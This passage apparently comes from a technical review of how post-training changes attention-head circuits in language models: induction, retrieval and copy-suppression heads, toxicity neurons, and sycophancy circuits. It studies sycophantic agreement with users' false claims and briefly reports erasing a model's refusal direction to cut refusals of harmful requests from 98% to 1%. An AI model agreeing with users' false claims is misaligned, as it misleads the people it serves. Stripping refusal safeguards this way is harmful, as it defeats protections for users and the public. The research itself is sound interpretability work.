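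Researchers have since disputed what the percentages mean. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. But the models store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with finer steps for smaller numbers, so a weight of 0.0005 can move by two steps and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues used a tolerance proportional to the weight and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. That is still far more than after supervised fine-tuning, where they found at most 18.8%.

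Rounding also hides small updates. Training usually keeps a second, more precise copy of the weights. In five reinforcement learning set-ups, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (*SparseRL-Sync*, 2026) found that over 99.4% of the precise weights changed at each step, but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the BF16 weights did. Miahi and Belilovsky (*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, 2026) attribute this difference to the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. An update disappears in BF16 if it is smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. A typical step is 0.000003, so the BF16 weight changes only after some 26 steps in the same direction. The optimizer matters too, as plain gradient descent changes far fewer weights than the usual AdamW, according to *Do We Need Adam?* (2026).

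Training produces an update for nearly every weight rather than selecting a small set, but most of the updates are too small to change the weight after rounding. A model that runs in BF16 computes with the same values for the unchanged weights as before training, though how many weights stay unchanged depends partly on the number format and the learning rate.

The location of the changes would be more informative than their number. In the DPO and PRIME models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, nearly every layer and every type of weight matrix received a similar share. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) instead reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changed mostly the middle layers of 7-billion-parameter models. Neither result isolates copying heads, which make up too little of a model for the overall percentages to reveal much about them. Tulu-3 8B has 1,024 attention heads,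 each with about a million query and output weights of its own. Rewriting all of those weights in a hundred heads would alter only 1.3% of the model, whereas DPO altered 18.6% of it.

The singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix amplifies different directions of its input, provide better evidence against wholesale removal. Zhu and colleagues found that these values stayed nearly identical, and the strongest directions rotated only slightly, in two Llama-3 8B models trained with DPO and SimPO. Erasing several strong copying heads in one layer would probably cause larger changes. Halving the output of a single head might not, since each matrix combines the weights of all the heads in its layer. Both models also started from a finished assistant, so the comparison doesn't show what the original post-training changed.

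### Why a small change can have a large effect

Small weight changes do not imply small changes in behaviour. For example, one output of a weight matrix might multiply each of 4,096 inputs of size 1 by a weight of size 0.02 and add the results. If the signs are unrelated, most of the terms cancel, and the output is typically about 0.02 × √4,096 = 1.28.

Suppose every weight changes by 0.0001, which is 0.5% of its size, with the signs chosen to match one particular input pattern. On that pattern the changes all add up, and the output moves by 4,096 × 0.0001 = 0.41, about a third of its usual size. On an unrelated pattern the changes mostly cancel, and the output moves by about 0.006. A small change to the weights can therefore have a strong effect in one kind of context, such as after an assistant marker, and almost none elsewhere.

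Attention can then magnify the effect, because a head's shares of attention depend exponentially on how well its queries and keys match. In the worked example, lowering B's matching score by 3.8 relative to the other positions cuts the attention to B from 0.8 to 0.08. Many small shifts across earlier layers could add up to a drop of that size.

Experiments with restricted training support the general point. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each matrix. Zhu and colleagues cite a report that even a rank-one addition, the simplest possible kind, can match full reinforcement learning. This could be consistent with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that the updates from ordinary training had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, because rank counts every independent direction, however weak, and most of those directions may contribute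 little. DPO training against toxic text also altered a model's behaviour while changing its weights only slightly.

Training could easily produce such a localized effect through a suppressor or through earlier layers, and the mixed rewards on different prompts would favour it. But the same arithmetic applies to a head's own query weights, so training could also have partly changed the head itself.

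### Does reinforcement learning preserve circuits better than fine-tuning?

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared which heads a model uses before and after training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. To find the circuit in each model, they patched in head outputs from an altered question and searched for a small set of heads whose patched outputs changed the answer to match the altered question.

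The search selected 297 heads in the original model. After reinforcement learning, the model still used about 68% of them, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning alone. Yet the model's answers were further from the original's after reinforcement learning, as measured by KL divergence. How far a model's outputs move is evidently a poor guide to how much its circuits change.

These percentages should be compared with chance, however. The original circuit contains more than half of the model's 576 heads, and the one found after reinforcement learning is almost as large. A random set of that size would include 51% of the original heads, and a random set the size of the fine-tuned model's circuit would include 46%. Reinforcement learning keeps its advantage in this comparison, but 68% is closer to chance than it seems, and part of the mismatch may come from the method used to find the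 circuits. Since reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model, its higher overlap also suggests that some heads dropped out of the circuit and later returned, which Rojas Nunez and colleagues consider possible. If so, fine-tuning had not erased those heads.

These heads were for answering chemistry questions in one small model, and the reward came from an answer key, so preference training may differ. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) estimated how strongly the components of four model pairs influence one another on mathematics problems. On one problem set, GRPO strengthened the average connection in DeepSeekMath by 4% to 19%, depending on how much of each answer they analyzed. For a Qwen2.5 model trained with DPO, the change ranged from a 4% fall to a 2% rise. We therefore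 can't assume that results for DPO also hold for RLHF with PPO, or the reverse.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning acts through particular heads. *Ghost Heads Across Training*, a 2026 conference paper, followed OLMo-3-7B from pretraining to a stage called RL-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. On mathematics problems, RL-Zero made the model's first attempt more reliable but did not increase the share of problems it could solve within 32 attempts. A test of sensitivity to noise and another that used a verifier to rerank answers suggested a diffuse shift across the whole model rather than a reorganization of individual circuits. If human feedback worked in the same way, copying might decline through many small changes, and no single ablation or transplant would restore it.

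But reinforcement learning can also act through a few heads. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studied models that skip their written reasoning when the prompt contains an empty reasoning block. Only five to seven heads in each model gave that block at least 10% of their attention. When the researchers swapped single heads between the original and the trained model, the heads with the largest effects also attended strongly to the block, so reinforcement learning had changed the behaviour largely through heads that already controlled it.

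The reward may determine which of these patterns appears. *RECAP* (2026) trained vision-language models with an objective that rewarded looking back at the image, and the attention involved became concentrated in fewer of the heads that already did this. Ordinary GRPO on the same data produced no comparable shift. Training on general preference data is probably closer to the GRPO case, because copying a user's mistake is only one of many things that affect which answer raters prefer. Training on data collected to stop a model from giving in to users could affect the cue-following heads much more directly.

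## Are the copying heads still there after post-training?

The most direct way to look for removal is to compare every head's score in a base model with its score in the assistant made from it. Bajaj and colleagues did this for induction heads in four model families. Their results make wholesale removal unlikely, mainly because of what happened when they switched heads off. The scores themselves are hard to interpret.

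### Induction scores in four model families

Bajaj and colleagues measured the heads' average induction score in both versions of each model on the same plain-text input. They also ran their 500-word test, which measures the probability the model gives to the word that followed the repeated word when it first appeared. The table gives both results, with the standard deviation of the scores after the ± sign.

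| Model | Version | Mean induction score | Next-word probability, heads intact | 100 top induction heads off | 100 random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | base | 0.34 ± 0.05 | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.93% |
| | tuned | 0.31 ± 0.05 | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.17% |
| Mistral-7B | base | 0.54 ± 0.06 | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| | tuned | 0.50 ± 0.08 | 4.4% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | base | 0.26 ± 0.08 | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
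| | tuned | 0.26 ± 0.07 | 0.54% | 0.02% | 0.59% |
| Gemma-2-9B | base | 0.45 ± 0.14 | 7.1% | 0.21% | 0.48% |
| | tuned | 0.48 ± 0.13 | 0.50% | 0.16% | 1.4% |

(For the tuned versions, the "intact" figures come from runs with one random head off, which should make little difference.)

The mean scores changed by at most 0.04. They fell in Llama and Mistral, stayed the same in Qwen, and rose in Gemma, mostly in its later layers.

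The next-word probabilities changed far more than the induction scores. In Mistral the probability rose about seventyfold while the mean score fell, and in Gemma it dropped to a fourteenth while the mean score rose. So how much a model copies can change a lot while its induction score stays nearly constant. The probability in Gemma may have dropped just because the tuned model puts more probability on words outside the list, such as the start of a reply, and not because anything suppresses copying.

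Tuning also changed what Mistral copies. Suppose the list contains "lamp chair" and ends with a second "lamp". Among the words on the list, the base model gives the highest probability to another "lamp", while the tuned model gives it to "chair". Bajaj and colleagues describe this as a shift from copying the current token to retrieving the one that followed it earlier.

The heads needed to predict the successor were probably already in the base model, since its mean induction score was slightly higher than the tuned model's. Other heads seem to have interfered with them. When Bajaj and colleagues switched off 100 random heads from outside the 300 with the highest induction scores, the base model also came to favour "chair" over "lamp". But the probability of "chair" only reached 0.09%, so reduced interference probably doesn't explain the tuned model's 4.4%. Post-training may have strengthened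 what the induction heads write or changed how later layers use it, but the experiment can't distinguish between these.

### What the mean is taken over

Bajaj and colleagues report that most heads in a model have similar scores, so the mean seems to include all of them. A mean of 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.05 would then imply that nearly every head in Llama-3.1-8B gives about a third of its attention to the one token that induction requires. This is surprising because, at each position, a head divides its attention among more than a thousand earlier tokens.

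In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) found a very different distribution in the closely related Llama-3-8B. Only about 3% of its heads scored 0.3 or higher, and some of those reached 0.98. Even if every other head had scored just under 0.3, the mean would have been at most 0.32. They used a different prompt (50 random tokens, repeated four times), but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) also used 0.3 as the threshold for an induction head and found only 13 to 15 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters.

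The absolute scores in the table are therefore doubtful. The ranking of the heads is more believable, because switching off the top-ranked heads usually hurt copying more than switching off random ones. The effect is least clear in base Gemma. With 20 heads off, the next-word probability was about 5% whether the heads were top-ranked or random, and a clear difference appeared only at 30 heads (0.2% against 2.2%).

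The mean is also a poor way to detect removal. Suppose about 30 of Llama's 1,024 heads do most of the induction, as the 3% figure suggests, and each scores 0.9. If post-training reduced all 30 scores to zero, the mean over all heads would fall by about 0.03. The table shows a drop of that size, so the means alone can't rule out that post-training destroyed Llama's entire induction circuit.

### Switching heads off when the task is to copy

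Llama's behaviour on another task rules this out. Bajaj and colleagues wrote prompts with ten lists of 14 letters. Each list except the last was followed by a copy, and the model had to copy the last one. They measured how often the model followed a letter it had produced with the next letter in the list. Mistral and Gemma did not reliably learn the task, but Llama and Qwen did.

| Model | Version | Heads intact | 50 top induction heads off | 50 random heads off |
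|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | base | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| | tuned | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | base | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| | tuned | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Both versions of Llama copy almost perfectly here, although neither favoured the next word much in the 500-word test. Evidently, a model that copies little on one kind of prompt may still be able to copy.

The tuned models also still depend on heads with high induction scores. Switching off these heads did more damage than switching off random heads, and the gap was larger in the tuned versions than in the base versions, where switching off 50 random heads also did noticeable damage. The gap of 0.16 for base Llama is not very reliable because its results vary so much from prompt to prompt. This is good evidence that tuning did not remove the induction circuit as a whole in these two models.

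The evidence that individual heads stayed the same is much weaker. With 25 top induction heads turned off, tuned Qwen still continued with the right letter 91% of the time, compared with 57% for base Qwen. Post-training may have spread copying over more heads, or made other heads better at compensating for the ones turned off.

Bajaj and colleagues used only plain text and assistants that had finished post-training, so their results provide little evidence about human feedback in particular. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have tracked literal copying across the checkpoints of an RLHF run in both plain text and chat format. The public Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 checkpoints would make such a study feasible, at least for DPO.

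### Retrieval heads in base and chat models

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a comparison of this kind for retrieval heads. The researchers hid a sentence in a long unrelated text and asked a question that the sentence answered. They counted a head as copying a token if its strongest attention fell on that token in the hidden sentence while the model was producing the same token. A head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies nine out of ten scores 0.9. When they averaged each head's score over about 600 tests, only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1.

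Wu and colleagues then compared base models with models derived from them. Two of the derived models were chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, which they list as products of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The others came from changes such as further pretraining on longer texts. The retrieval scores of a base model and its variants had a correlation above 0.8, while the correlation between different families was below 0.1. A low correlation is expected between separately trained models, because nothing makes head 7 in one model do the same job as head 7 in another. It is still a useful reference point, because a chat model that had lost its retrieval heads and formed new ones in arbitrary places would also have a correlation near zero with its base model.

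A correlation above 0.8 between heads' retrieval scores before and after post-training suggests that most of the strong retrieval heads kept their role. But the correlation would also be high if every head had weakened by the same proportion. If three heads' scores fell from 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, the correlation would be 1. The score also uses only the head's attention and the token the model produces, so it doesn't measure how much the head contributed to that token.

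Wu and colleagues switched off 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all attention heads, in each model they tested. Every model then scored below 50 on finding a hidden sentence, while switching off random heads lowered scores much less. In Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, switching off retrieval heads also lowered the score for answering questions about news articles by up to 23.1%. So at least one chat model trained with human feedback still used these heads.

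Retrieval heads also survived further training in later work on much smaller models, although that training was more pretraining rather than human feedback. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) found that in one model with 0.6 billion parameters, all the earlier retrieval heads remained after another 8 billion tokens, and the average count rose from four to seven.

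In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue against treating retrieval heads as a fixed set. They recorded which heads were copying at each token. In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads were active at a typical token, but 238 were active at least once. The overlap between the active heads and the 20 best heads on average, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.35 for this model and between 0.18 and 0.46 across five models.

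A value of 0.35 means that about eight or nine of the 13 active heads are in the fixed set of 20. The highest possible value is 0.65, because 13 heads can share at most 13 with a set of 20. Lin and colleagues also report that the value falls to 0.12 when they use the 100 best heads. The highest possible value for 13 heads against 100 is 0.13, so nearly all the active heads at a typical token must be among those 100. This contradicts their conclusion that even a larger fixed set misses most of the active heads.

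But retrieval also depends on which of the hundred heads act on a given token. Switching off the heads active at each token hurt retrieval much more than switching off the same number of heads with the best average scores. Some of that difference is expected, because Lin and colleagues chose the active heads after checking which token the model was about to produce. Still, a base model and its chat version could have the same average scores and use different heads for the same token. This would not show up in Wu and colleagues' averages, and Lin and colleagues did not compare base models with tuned ones.

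### Heads that join or leave a circuit

Some studies report large changes in which heads matter after post-training. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, searched for the circuit that a small Qwen model uses on competition mathematics, before and after several kinds of training. The original model's circuit had 56 heads. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions added 34 new heads, and a version that DeepSeek had trained on a stronger model's reasoning had 32 new ones. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, added only 19 or 20. The heads added by fine-tuning mostly stayed, while GRPO added and dropped heads as the reward rose and fell. About a third of the original heads were missing from the circuit of the DeepSeek version.

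A head can join a circuit without having learned anything new, because a search of this kind keeps only the strongest connections, and a small change in strength can move a head from just outside the circuit to just inside it. Park and colleagues also used different texts for the two kinds of model, each starting in that model's own style ("To determine the ..." or "Okay, so I have this problem ..."), and this difference alone could change which heads are active.

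It is unclear from the ablations how much the new heads matter. In the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek version, switching off a group of them lowered the score on one competition from 30.0 to 26.6, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter version, switching off a group raised the score from 40.0 to 53.3.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, come closer to the question, because one of their tasks is literal copying. The model reads "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" and has to continue with "ley". They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on various tasks and measured how far each task's circuit moved with

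$$D = \sum_{(i,j)} \left| I_{ij}^{\text{after}} - I_{ij}^{\text{before}} \right|$$

where $I_{ij}$ is how much the model's output changes when they patch the connection from component $i$ to component $j$. Attention components moved more than neuron blocks. In Mistral-7B, the attention part of the copying circuit moved about 40% further than that of two factual tasks. It moved further still when Chen and colleagues trained the model on up to ten other tasks at the same time, which is closer to real post-training.

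This is probably the best evidence that copying circuits are not simply fixed. But $D$ doesn't distinguish between the three explanations. If a later component learns to cancel a copying head, patching the head's output changes the answer less, so $D$ increases even though the head hasn't changed. $D$ also increases when the model gets better at the task, and its accuracy on the copying task rose by 24 percentage points in this experiment. Some of the movement may also be noise. When Chen and colleagues measured the copying circuit twice in the same checkpoint, using different examples, the rankings of its attention connections had a correlation of only 0.66.

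They also trained Mistral-7B to stop copying. Its accuracy on the copying task fell to 13%, so fine-tuning can evidently eliminate most of this behaviour when that is the goal. The model then answered only 32% of four-option science questions correctly, where guessing gives 25%. Mistral-7B scored 47% on the same questions when it was instead trained in a similar way to forget facts about biology. This fits the argument that removing a copying circuit would harm the model's other abilities, although the unlearning method could also have caused the damage.

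Chen and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning throughout, which may be more disruptive than reinforcement learning. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared features, which are recurring patterns in a model's activations, and found that supervised fine-tuning replaced many of them while reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers kept most. A typical RLHF pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning, so any large change to the copying heads may well occur before the training on human feedback.

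Other comparisons suggest that post-training adds new mechanisms or adjusts the strength of existing ones. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) examined the heads that identify a task from examples in the prompt. Post-training did not seem to adapt these heads, and the model apparently acquired a separate mechanism for following instructions. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that post-training in Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed the heads that retrieve answers but strengthened those that carry a user's stated opinion. *Many Biases, One Circuit* also cites a 2026 study by Gupta and Gupta, which found that supervised fine-tuning and DPO made models rely more on the supplied context, largely by reusing mechanisms from the starting model.

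### Knowledge, truth and refusal

Whether post-training changes a mechanism may depend on whether the training targets it. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested this for several things other than copying, mainly in the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families.

To locate factual knowledge, they first took a true statement and a false one, such as two sentences that place different cities in the same country, and patched the model's activations from the true statement into the false one, one layer and one token at a time. They recorded where this made the model more likely to answer "TRUE". The resulting maps for base and tuned Llama correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Patching activations from the base model into the tuned model nearly always worked, but patching in the opposite direction often failed. The tuned model could still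 use the base model's representations, but it had also developed new ones that the base model couldn't use.

Du and colleagues next looked for a direction in the residual stream that separates true statements from false ones. The directions in the base and tuned models were very similar. Replacing the tuned model's direction with the base model's changed a classifier's accuracy on the tuned model by less than four percentage points.

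Refusal was different, because the base model's refusal direction had little effect on the tuned Llama. The tuned model refused 98% of harmful requests. Du and colleagues cut that to 1% by erasing the tuned model's own refusal direction from its activations, but only to 95% by erasing the base model's. Adding the tuned model's own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8% of them.

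Developers deliberately train an assistant to refuse harmful requests, whereas a model learns facts, and some sense of which statements are true, mostly in pretraining. Literal copying resembles factual knowledge because it develops early in pretraining and the assistant needs it for ordinary work. Following a user's wrong suggestion could be closer to refusal if raters consistently reward or punish it. Du and colleagues didn't examine copying heads, so this is only an analogy, but it is a reason to expect post-training to change cue-following heads more than induction heads.

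## Do later layers cancel the copying?

Most induction and retrieval heads seem to survive post-training, so if an assistant copies less than its base model, its later layers may be cancelling the copying. The model would not have to learn to do this from scratch, because pretraining already produces heads that suppress copying.

### How a copy-suppression head works

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, analyzed one such head in GPT-2 Small, a small base model. They call it L10H7, for head 7 in layer 10. On the text "All's fair in love and", suppression takes three steps:

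1. Earlier components raise the logit of a token that is already in the context, in this case "love".
2. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes the right word, "war", more probable.

L10H7 differs most from an induction head in the second step. An induction head forms its query from the current token and attends to the token that followed it earlier in the text. L10H7's query depends on the token the model is about to predict, which the residual stream at the last position already partly encodes. The best match is an earlier copy of that token. If no earlier component predicts a repeat, the head finds no strong match and does little to suppress copying.

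McDougall and colleagues checked both parts of this mechanism by calculating from the head's weights how it would treat each token in the vocabulary. For about 96% of tokens, a query that predicts the token matched the token's own key better than any other key. For about 85%, attending to the token made its logit one of the ten that fell most. They then ran the model on web text and kept only the part of the head's output that suppresses predicted tokens, which preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

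GPT-2 Medium has similar heads, and Pythia models have weaker ones. McDougall and colleagues did not work out the mechanism in larger models or explain what determines how strongly the head acts in a given context. The second question matters for assistants because they should be able to repeat details such as a customer's name without also repeating the customer's mistakes.

### Copying and suppression in base models

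A copying head and a suppressing head can act on the same token in the same prompt. This happens in GPT-2 Small on sentences about John and Mary going shopping that break off at "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", where the correct next word is "John". Three heads, called name movers, copy "John" to the end of the prompt. L10H7 and a second suppressor, L11H10, then lower the logit for "John" even though it is correct, but not enough to change the model's first choice.

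When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers, the suppressors attended less to "John" and lowered its logit less. This weaker suppression accounted for 39% of the compensation from later heads. The two suppressors also compensate for each other, since L11H10 often suppresses a token more strongly when L10H7 is off.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) traces the development of both kinds of head in three Pythia models. The prompts repeat the wrong name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". For a period early in pretraining, the models prefer "John". At the low point, the 160-million-parameter model gave the right name the higher logit on only 32% of prompts. A group of copying heads was partly responsible. Replacing their outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name moved the logit difference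 by 0.80 in favour of the right name.

To check that these heads copy, Dahiya and Blondin changed the name the heads read at the first "John" and left the rest of the prompt alone. The heads then promoted the substituted name.

One head that hardly acted at the low point became a strong suppressor later:

| Suppressing head in Pythia-160M | Low point (step 2,000) | 1,000 steps later | End of pretraining |
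|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the second mention of the repeated name | 0.009 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Output in the direction that raises that name's logit | −0.03 | −1.3 | −6.2 |

The head's attention was almost fully developed after 1,000 steps, but its output then grew nearly fivefold, so measuring attention alone would miss most of the increase in suppression.

Dahiya and Blondin then took the model at its low point and replaced only the head's weights with those from the end of pretraining. The model now preferred the right name on 69% of prompts. Across the three models, this transplant closed between 35% and 68% of the gap in logit difference between the low point and the end of pretraining. Changing one suppressing head can therefore reverse a model's preference without altering the weights of any copying head. However, the transplant carried over nearly all of pretraining's changes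 to that head, and post-training usually changes weights far less.

The main experiments measure the copying heads at the low point, so they don't establish that the same heads still copy at the end of pretraining. One result hints that some copying continues. Replacing the residual stream at the first "John" with a random vector shifted the logit difference towards "Mary" by 2.15 at the low point and by 2.08 at the end. The first mention evidently still promotes the wrong name, though possibly through different heads.

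*From Copying to Composition* (2026) also reports that copying heads stay active when other heads come to determine the answer. The copying heads' effect was as large after 1,049 billion tokens of pretraining as after 168 billion. The researchers selected the heads again at each checkpoint, so the result shows that the model still had copying heads, but not that they were the same ones.

Base models already contain both copying heads and heads that suppress copying, so post-training could reduce copying by strengthening a suppression head where copying is unwanted. Earlier layers might trigger that head by representing an instruction or a user's claim differently. This would still be downstream suppression as long as the copying heads kept writing the copied token.

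### A stronger suppressor in a tuned Llama model

In an informal experiment published as a forum post, a suppressor was stronger after post-training. The experiment compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on a prompt that contains an instruction to rephrase the adjectives in "The quick fox jumps over the dog" and ends with "Rephrased sentence: The". The base model tends to repeat "quick", while the tuned model tends to produce "swift".

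Two heads in layer 30, near the end of the model, seem to have opposing effects. L30H31 lowers the logit of "quick", and L30H29 promotes "quick" and its synonyms.

| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "swift" minus logit of "quick" | −1.02 | 7.37 |
| Contribution of L30H31 to that difference | 2.13 | 5.7 |
| Attention of L30H31 to "quick" | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Attention of L30H29 to "quick" | 0.17 | 0.03 |

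The suppressor's attention to "quick" is 2.3 times as high in the tuned model, and its contribution is 2.7 times as high. If the contribution grows in proportion to attention, most of the increase comes from the higher attention rather than from a change in the head's output for a given amount of attention. The higher attention could come from changes in the head's query and key weights or in its inputs, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

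The rival head's attention to "quick" fell by more than four-fifths. Downstream suppression alone would not have changed that attention, and the rival head is in the same layer as the suppressor, so neither can respond to the other's output. The tuned model apparently combines a stronger suppressor with a copying head that attends elsewhere, and no single test would fully reverse this kind of mixed change.

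The suppressor has a modest effect on its own. Inserting its output from the tuned model into the base model closed only 0.2 of the gap in logit difference, though this was the largest effect of any head. The next two heads closed 0.06 each. Most of the change therefore comes from elsewhere, probably from many small contributions and from the blocks of neurons, which the experiment didn't examine closely.

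This is weak evidence about human feedback. The experiment used one type of sentence, in plain text without the chat template, and measured only the next token. The tuned model had also been through all of post-training. Because the prompt includes an instruction to replace the word, a stronger suppressor here may just reflect better instruction following. A model may resist a user's wrong answer in some other way.

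### Toxicity and the neurons that remained

The best-known evidence that preference training can bypass a mechanism without removing it comes from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), a study of toxic text and neurons in GPT-2 Medium. Each neuron has a key vector, which determines what activates it, and a value vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognize toxic text and selected the neurons whose value vectors were most similar to the probe's direction. Many of these vectors raise the logits of insults and swear words.

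They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Training hardly changed any of the model's weights, including those of the toxic neurons. But these neurons became less active, because small changes across earlier layers moved the residual stream away from the inputs that activate them.

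This result describes an upstream change by the definitions used for copying, although people often cite it as evidence that training suppresses an unwanted behaviour. The toxic neurons keep their weights but receive different inputs, and Lee and colleagues do not attribute the improvement to a later component that cancels the neurons' output.

Multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten reversed DPO's effect, raising the toxicity score to 0.458. The neurons can evidently still produce toxic text. But this doesn't prove that DPO reduced toxicity by making them less active, since such a large boost might overwhelm a change DPO made elsewhere.

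In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested whether lower activity in toxic neurons explains the drop in toxicity after DPO. They took four pretrained models and set the activations of selected toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. This should have reproduced most of the drop if the explanation were right, but it reproduced between 2.5% and 24%.

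Yang and colleagues then patched much larger groups of neurons. These included neurons that pushed the residual stream towards toxicity less strongly after DPO and neurons that pushed it away from toxicity more strongly. The table gives the share of DPO's reduction in toxicity that each patch reproduces, calculated from the paper's reported scores.

| Model | 256 most toxic neurons | All neurons that promote toxicity less | Those, plus all neurons that oppose it more |
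|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23.9% | 98% | 121% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 63% | 117% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.5% | 62% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% | 12% | 85% |

In GPT-2 Medium, weaker promotion of toxicity is enough to explain nearly all of the effect. In Llama-3.1-8B it explains little, and most of the improvement appears only when stronger opposition is added. The same kind of training can therefore mainly weaken an unwanted signal in one model and mainly oppose it in another.

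These shares are rough. Yang and colleagues added the groups in a fixed order, and another order could give different shares. They also selected neurons that had moved in the helpful direction and left out the many that had moved the other way, which is probably why two of the totals exceed 100%. The opposing neurons are spread through the model, so not all of them come after the neurons they oppose.

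The reanalysis is a warning for studies of copying. Researchers could find that a copying head has intact weights but attends less to the copied token, and correctly call this an upstream change, even though the head might explain only a few percent of the change in behaviour. They would also have to measure how much of the change in behaviour disappears when they restore that head.

Toxicity is easier to train against than copying, because an assistant rarely needs to produce insults but often needs to copy. DPO can therefore push against toxicity on almost every prompt.

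### Does training mask a circuit for agreement?

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that post-training masks the circuit behind sycophancy (agreement with a user's false claim). The prompts have the form "I believe the answer to 'q' is w. Am I correct?", where w is wrong. For each attention head, Pandey measured how much the output at the last token differs between prompts with a wrong answer and those with the right one. Pandey also compared the heads on false and true statements that the model only had to judge. Heads that rank near the top on both measures form the shared circuit.

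The main comparison is between Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, two assistants with the same base model and different post-training.

| | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with false claims | 39% | 3.5% |
| Heads in the top 72 on both measures | 57 | 51 |
| Rise in agreement after removing the sycophancy direction | 10.5 points | 27 points |

The sycophancy direction is the average difference in the residual stream between prompts where the user's answer is wrong and prompts where it is right. After the new post-training, agreement fell by a factor of eleven, but the number of shared heads barely changed and removing the direction had a larger effect than before. Pandey concludes that the training reduced agreement but left the circuit in place.

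The counts alone can't show whether the same heads serve both functions before and after training. They measure how far the two rankings overlap within each model, so the 51 heads in the newer model need not be among the 57 in the older one. The overlap would be just as stable if training had moved both functions to new heads together. The same problem affects a second comparison, between Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, whose training included DPO. Agreement with false claims was 3.6 times as common in Zephyr as in Mistral, while the correlation between the two rankings went from 0.846 to 0.848.

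A more serious problem is that the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B seem to carry a signal that a claim is wrong, which helps the model disagree. When Pandey switched off all 13 of these heads, agreement with false claims rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements hardly changed. The heads' survival after training therefore doesn't show that a path for copying the user's answer has survived, since an assistant that has learned to resist false claims would probably keep these heads.

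The heads don't play this role in every model. In Qwen3-8B, which initially agreed with every false claim, switching them off lowered agreement by 61 points. In the two Llama models, replacing the heads' outputs with averages changed agreement by only about 3 points, and in Llama-3.1-70B the effect was no clearer than that of random heads. The evidence for the Llama models therefore comes largely from the sycophancy direction and from patching experiments.

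Removing the direction does not reveal a hidden copying path either. The direction separates wrong user answers from right ones, so a model without it has less information to tell them apart and may treat more false claims as true. Since an assistant should say yes to a user who is right, the model would then agree more often even if it had no mechanism for pleasing users. It can also agree by answering "yes", without copying any of the user's answer.

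One of Pandey's experiments suggests that some shared heads promote agreement. With every attention head in Gemma-2-2B ablated, restoring two shared heads brought agreement back to its normal level. But a model with nearly all its heads off can hardly move information from the question to the end of the prompt, so its agreement may be a default answer rather than the result of the process that makes the intact model agree.

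### Training against agreement

Pandey also trained two assistants with DPO to correct users who were wrong and agree with users who were right. A control run used the same prompts and the same amount of training, but swapped the preferred and rejected answers at random to remove the consistent preference.

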